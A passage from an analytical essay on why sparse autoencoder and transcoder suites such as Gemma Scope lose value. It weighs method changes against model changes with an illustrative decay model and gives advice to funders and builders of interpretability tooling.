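$V_{\text{release}}$ is the suite's actual value for a task at release, given the alternatives at that time. The first bracket is a correction and the second is obsolescence. Suppose a team expected an SAE to be worth 100 for detecting harmful requests, but a probe was already so good that the SAE added only 10. If the SAE adds 5 today, its estimated value has fallen by 95, of which 90 is a correction. Neither a new method nor a new model caused that 90, so the probing results support the claim less than they appear to.

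The suites were still useful. People made thousands of attribution graphs with the 2024 transcoders, and SAEs helped Smith and colleagues find flaws in their data. The Gemma Scope SAEs also remain a standard reference for people who study SAEs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, for instance, trains new BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on about 50 million tokens each and evaluates Gemma Scope SAEs of several widths at the same layer. The Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on at least 80 times as much data. A small team can't easily reproduce that training, but it can use the released dictionaries.

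The value of the newer alternatives is also uncertain, so an SAE suite may have lost less to them than their reception suggests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes two limits that the developers of natural language autoencoders list: the written descriptions can contain false claims about the activation, and the training objective may have degenerate solutions. Until other groups have tested the method more, an SAE suite remains a reasonable way to cross-check what an activation contains.

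### A simple model of the two causes

A small calculation shows how the frequency and size of changes combine. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration. If a change comes every $T$ months and removes a share $s$ of the suite's value, its yearly loss rate is

$$L = \frac{12}{T}\,s.$$

Let methods change every 12 months and remove 40% each time, and let models change every 9 months and remove 70%. The rates are then

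$$L_{\text{method}} = \frac{12}{12} \times 0.40 = 0.40, \qquad L_{\text{model}} = \frac{12}{9} \times 0.70 \approx 0.93.$$

Each change removes a share of whatever value is left, so a rate of 0.93 does not mean that 93% of the value is gone after a year. If the changes come at random times, independently of each other, the expected share left after $t$ years is $e^{-(0.40 + 0.93)t}$, which is 26% after one year and 7% after two.

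With these numbers, models do more than twice as much damage as methods. Changing one number at a time, the order reverses if:

- methods change more often than about every five months,
- models change less often than every 21 months, or
- a change of model removes less than 30% of the value.

Method change would also be the main cause of lost value if the loss from a change exceeded 93%, which is close to a total loss every year.

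For many researchers, 21 months between models is quite realistic. The right value for $T$ is how often a particular user has to switch, not how often Google releases something. The task matters for the same reason:

| Task | Method change | Model change | $L_{\text{method}}$ | $L_{\text{model}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing, any model will do | Every 12 months, 60% | Every 36 months, 90% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
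| Circuit tracing, newest model | Every 12 months, 60% | Every 9 months, 90% | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Steering, newest model | Every 24 months, 20% | Every 9 months, 70% | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Teaching | Every 36 months, 20% | Every 36 months, 30% | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Circuit tracing appears twice because whether method change is the main cause depends on the purpose of the tracing. Steering has a low method rate because nobody has shown that transcoders steer better than SAEs. It also loses somewhat less value with each model change because some steering vectors carry over between related models. In teaching, both rates are so low that a broken software library is probably the greater risk.

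Probing for a known concept doesn't fit into the table, because a linear probe may remove 90% of the suite's value once, at the start, leaving little for a new model to remove. If model changes then removed 90% of the remaining value every nine months, the annual rate of loss would be $1.33 \times 0.9 = 1.2$ times the remaining value. Since only a tenth of the original value remains, that is 0.12 of the original value per year. The probe is the main reason the suite is worth so little in this case, even though the method never changes again.

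The calculation also assumes that the two kinds of change are independent, which March 2025 suggests may not be true. If both happen on the same day, the suite keeps $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$ of its value and loses 0.82. If the method change is counted first, it accounts for 0.40 of the loss and the model change for 0.42. If the model change is counted first, it accounts for 0.70 and the method change for 0.12. Both divisions are correct, so reporting a single percentage for each cause means choosing an order, perhaps unknowingly.

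### What the answer changes for people who pay for suites

#### If methods are the greater risk

A funder who expects methods to change should keep the activations, with tokens in the same order at every site, though these won't help if the model is replaced.

Training several kinds of dictionary at once also spreads the risk. The first Gemma Scope included one set of transcoders, which took far less compute than the SAEs. Attribution graphs later gave those transcoders a use that nobody had planned for.

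A funder can also wait for a better method before training a suite. Suppose a suite costs 400 to train and produces results worth 30 a month, while a suite trained with the better method would cost the same and produce 50 a month. Over two years, training now and keeping the suite nets $24 \times 30 - 400 = 320$. If the better method is six months away, waiting for it nets $18 \times 50 - 400 = 500$. Training now and retraining in six months nets only 280, because the funder pays for two suites. But waiting beats training now and keeping the suite only if the better method arrives within about nine and a half months. A funder who waits 18 months loses 100.

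These figures don't account for models becoming outdated while the funder waits. They are also based on the assumption that training stays expensive. Smith and colleagues suggest looking for much cheaper ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality, even if the SAEs are somewhat worse. That would help against both risks, since a cheap suite that lasts a year may be a better purchase than an excellent one that lasts a year and a half.

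#### If models are the greater risk

In this case, the choice of model matters more than the choice of dictionary. The best candidates are open models that many people already study and that anyone may legally copy and keep. Gemma 4 has an advantage here because its Apache 2.0 licence lets people use and redistribute it freely. It also helps to choose a model whose activations a linear map can match to those of related models, because people can then use one suite to speed up training of the next.

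How soon a suite follows its model also matters. Lieberum and colleagues released the first Gemma Scope on the day Gemma 2 2B came out, and it covered the newest Gemma generation for more than seven months. Gemma Scope 2 appeared nine months after Gemma 3, so it covered the newest generation for three and a half months before Gemma 4 came out. Only a model's developer can train a suite before the model is released, so an outside funder may get more for its money by persuading the developer to start early than by paying for a suite afterwards.

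Builders should record the exact version of the model they used, not just its name. Google updated all sizes of Gemma 4 without changing the name, according to The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs*. The 31B model's score on one test of customer-service tasks rose by 10.1 points. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from new weights and how much from other changes, such as the prompt format. Someone who downloads Gemma 4 31B today can't assume it is the same model Kruger had trained SAEs on by May. The SAEs may work just as well on the updated version, but users should compare reconstruction errors on both versions before trusting the labels.

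Volunteers already make basic SAEs for small models, so funders on either side of this question could leave that work to them. Money would do more for what volunteers have mostly left out: dictionaries for large models, transcoders, labels for more than a few latents, and tests that would detect an SAE with a thousand active latents per token.

### Usage data that would settle it

Published download totals for Gemma models combine all the generations, so they don't show how many people still use Gemma 2. Google counted over 100 million downloads when it released Gemma 3, and *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) announced the billionth in August 2026.

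There are hardly any public usage figures for the suites. The model-sharing site Hugging Face lists downloads as untracked for the Gemma Scope 2 landing page, which McDougall and colleagues maintain. That page only links to the dictionaries, so the missing count is not evidence about demand. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of gemma-loupe either.

The most useful data would be monthly downloads or requests for each set of dictionaries, separated by model and type. Neuronpedia is well placed to publish them, because it hosts SAEs, per-layer transcoders and CLTs for the same model, Gemma 2 2B. Two dates would then serve as rough experiments:

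- If methods are the main cause, use of the older transcoders for Gemma 2 2B should have dropped after the CLTs arrived in August 2025, while use of the model itself held steady.
- If models are the main cause, use of all the Gemma 3 dictionaries should have dropped together after April 2026, whatever their type.

Downloads of the model provide a baseline. If, for example, monthly requests for the transcoders fell from 1,000 to 600 after August 2025 while downloads of Gemma 2 2B fell by 10%, the model's decline would explain a fall to about 900. The other 300 lost requests would need another explanation, such as the CLTs. A course that starts in September or one automated script could also produce a change of that size, so several months of data from several sites would be much better than one month from one site.

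Download counts would still not show what people wanted the dictionaries for. Finding out would require going through the papers that used each suite and recording the model, the type of dictionary, the task and any simpler tool the researchers tried. It would also help to ask teams that stopped using a suite whether they would have kept it if the same dictionaries had existed for their new model. A "yes" would suggest that they stopped because they changed models, and a "no" that they wanted a different tool.
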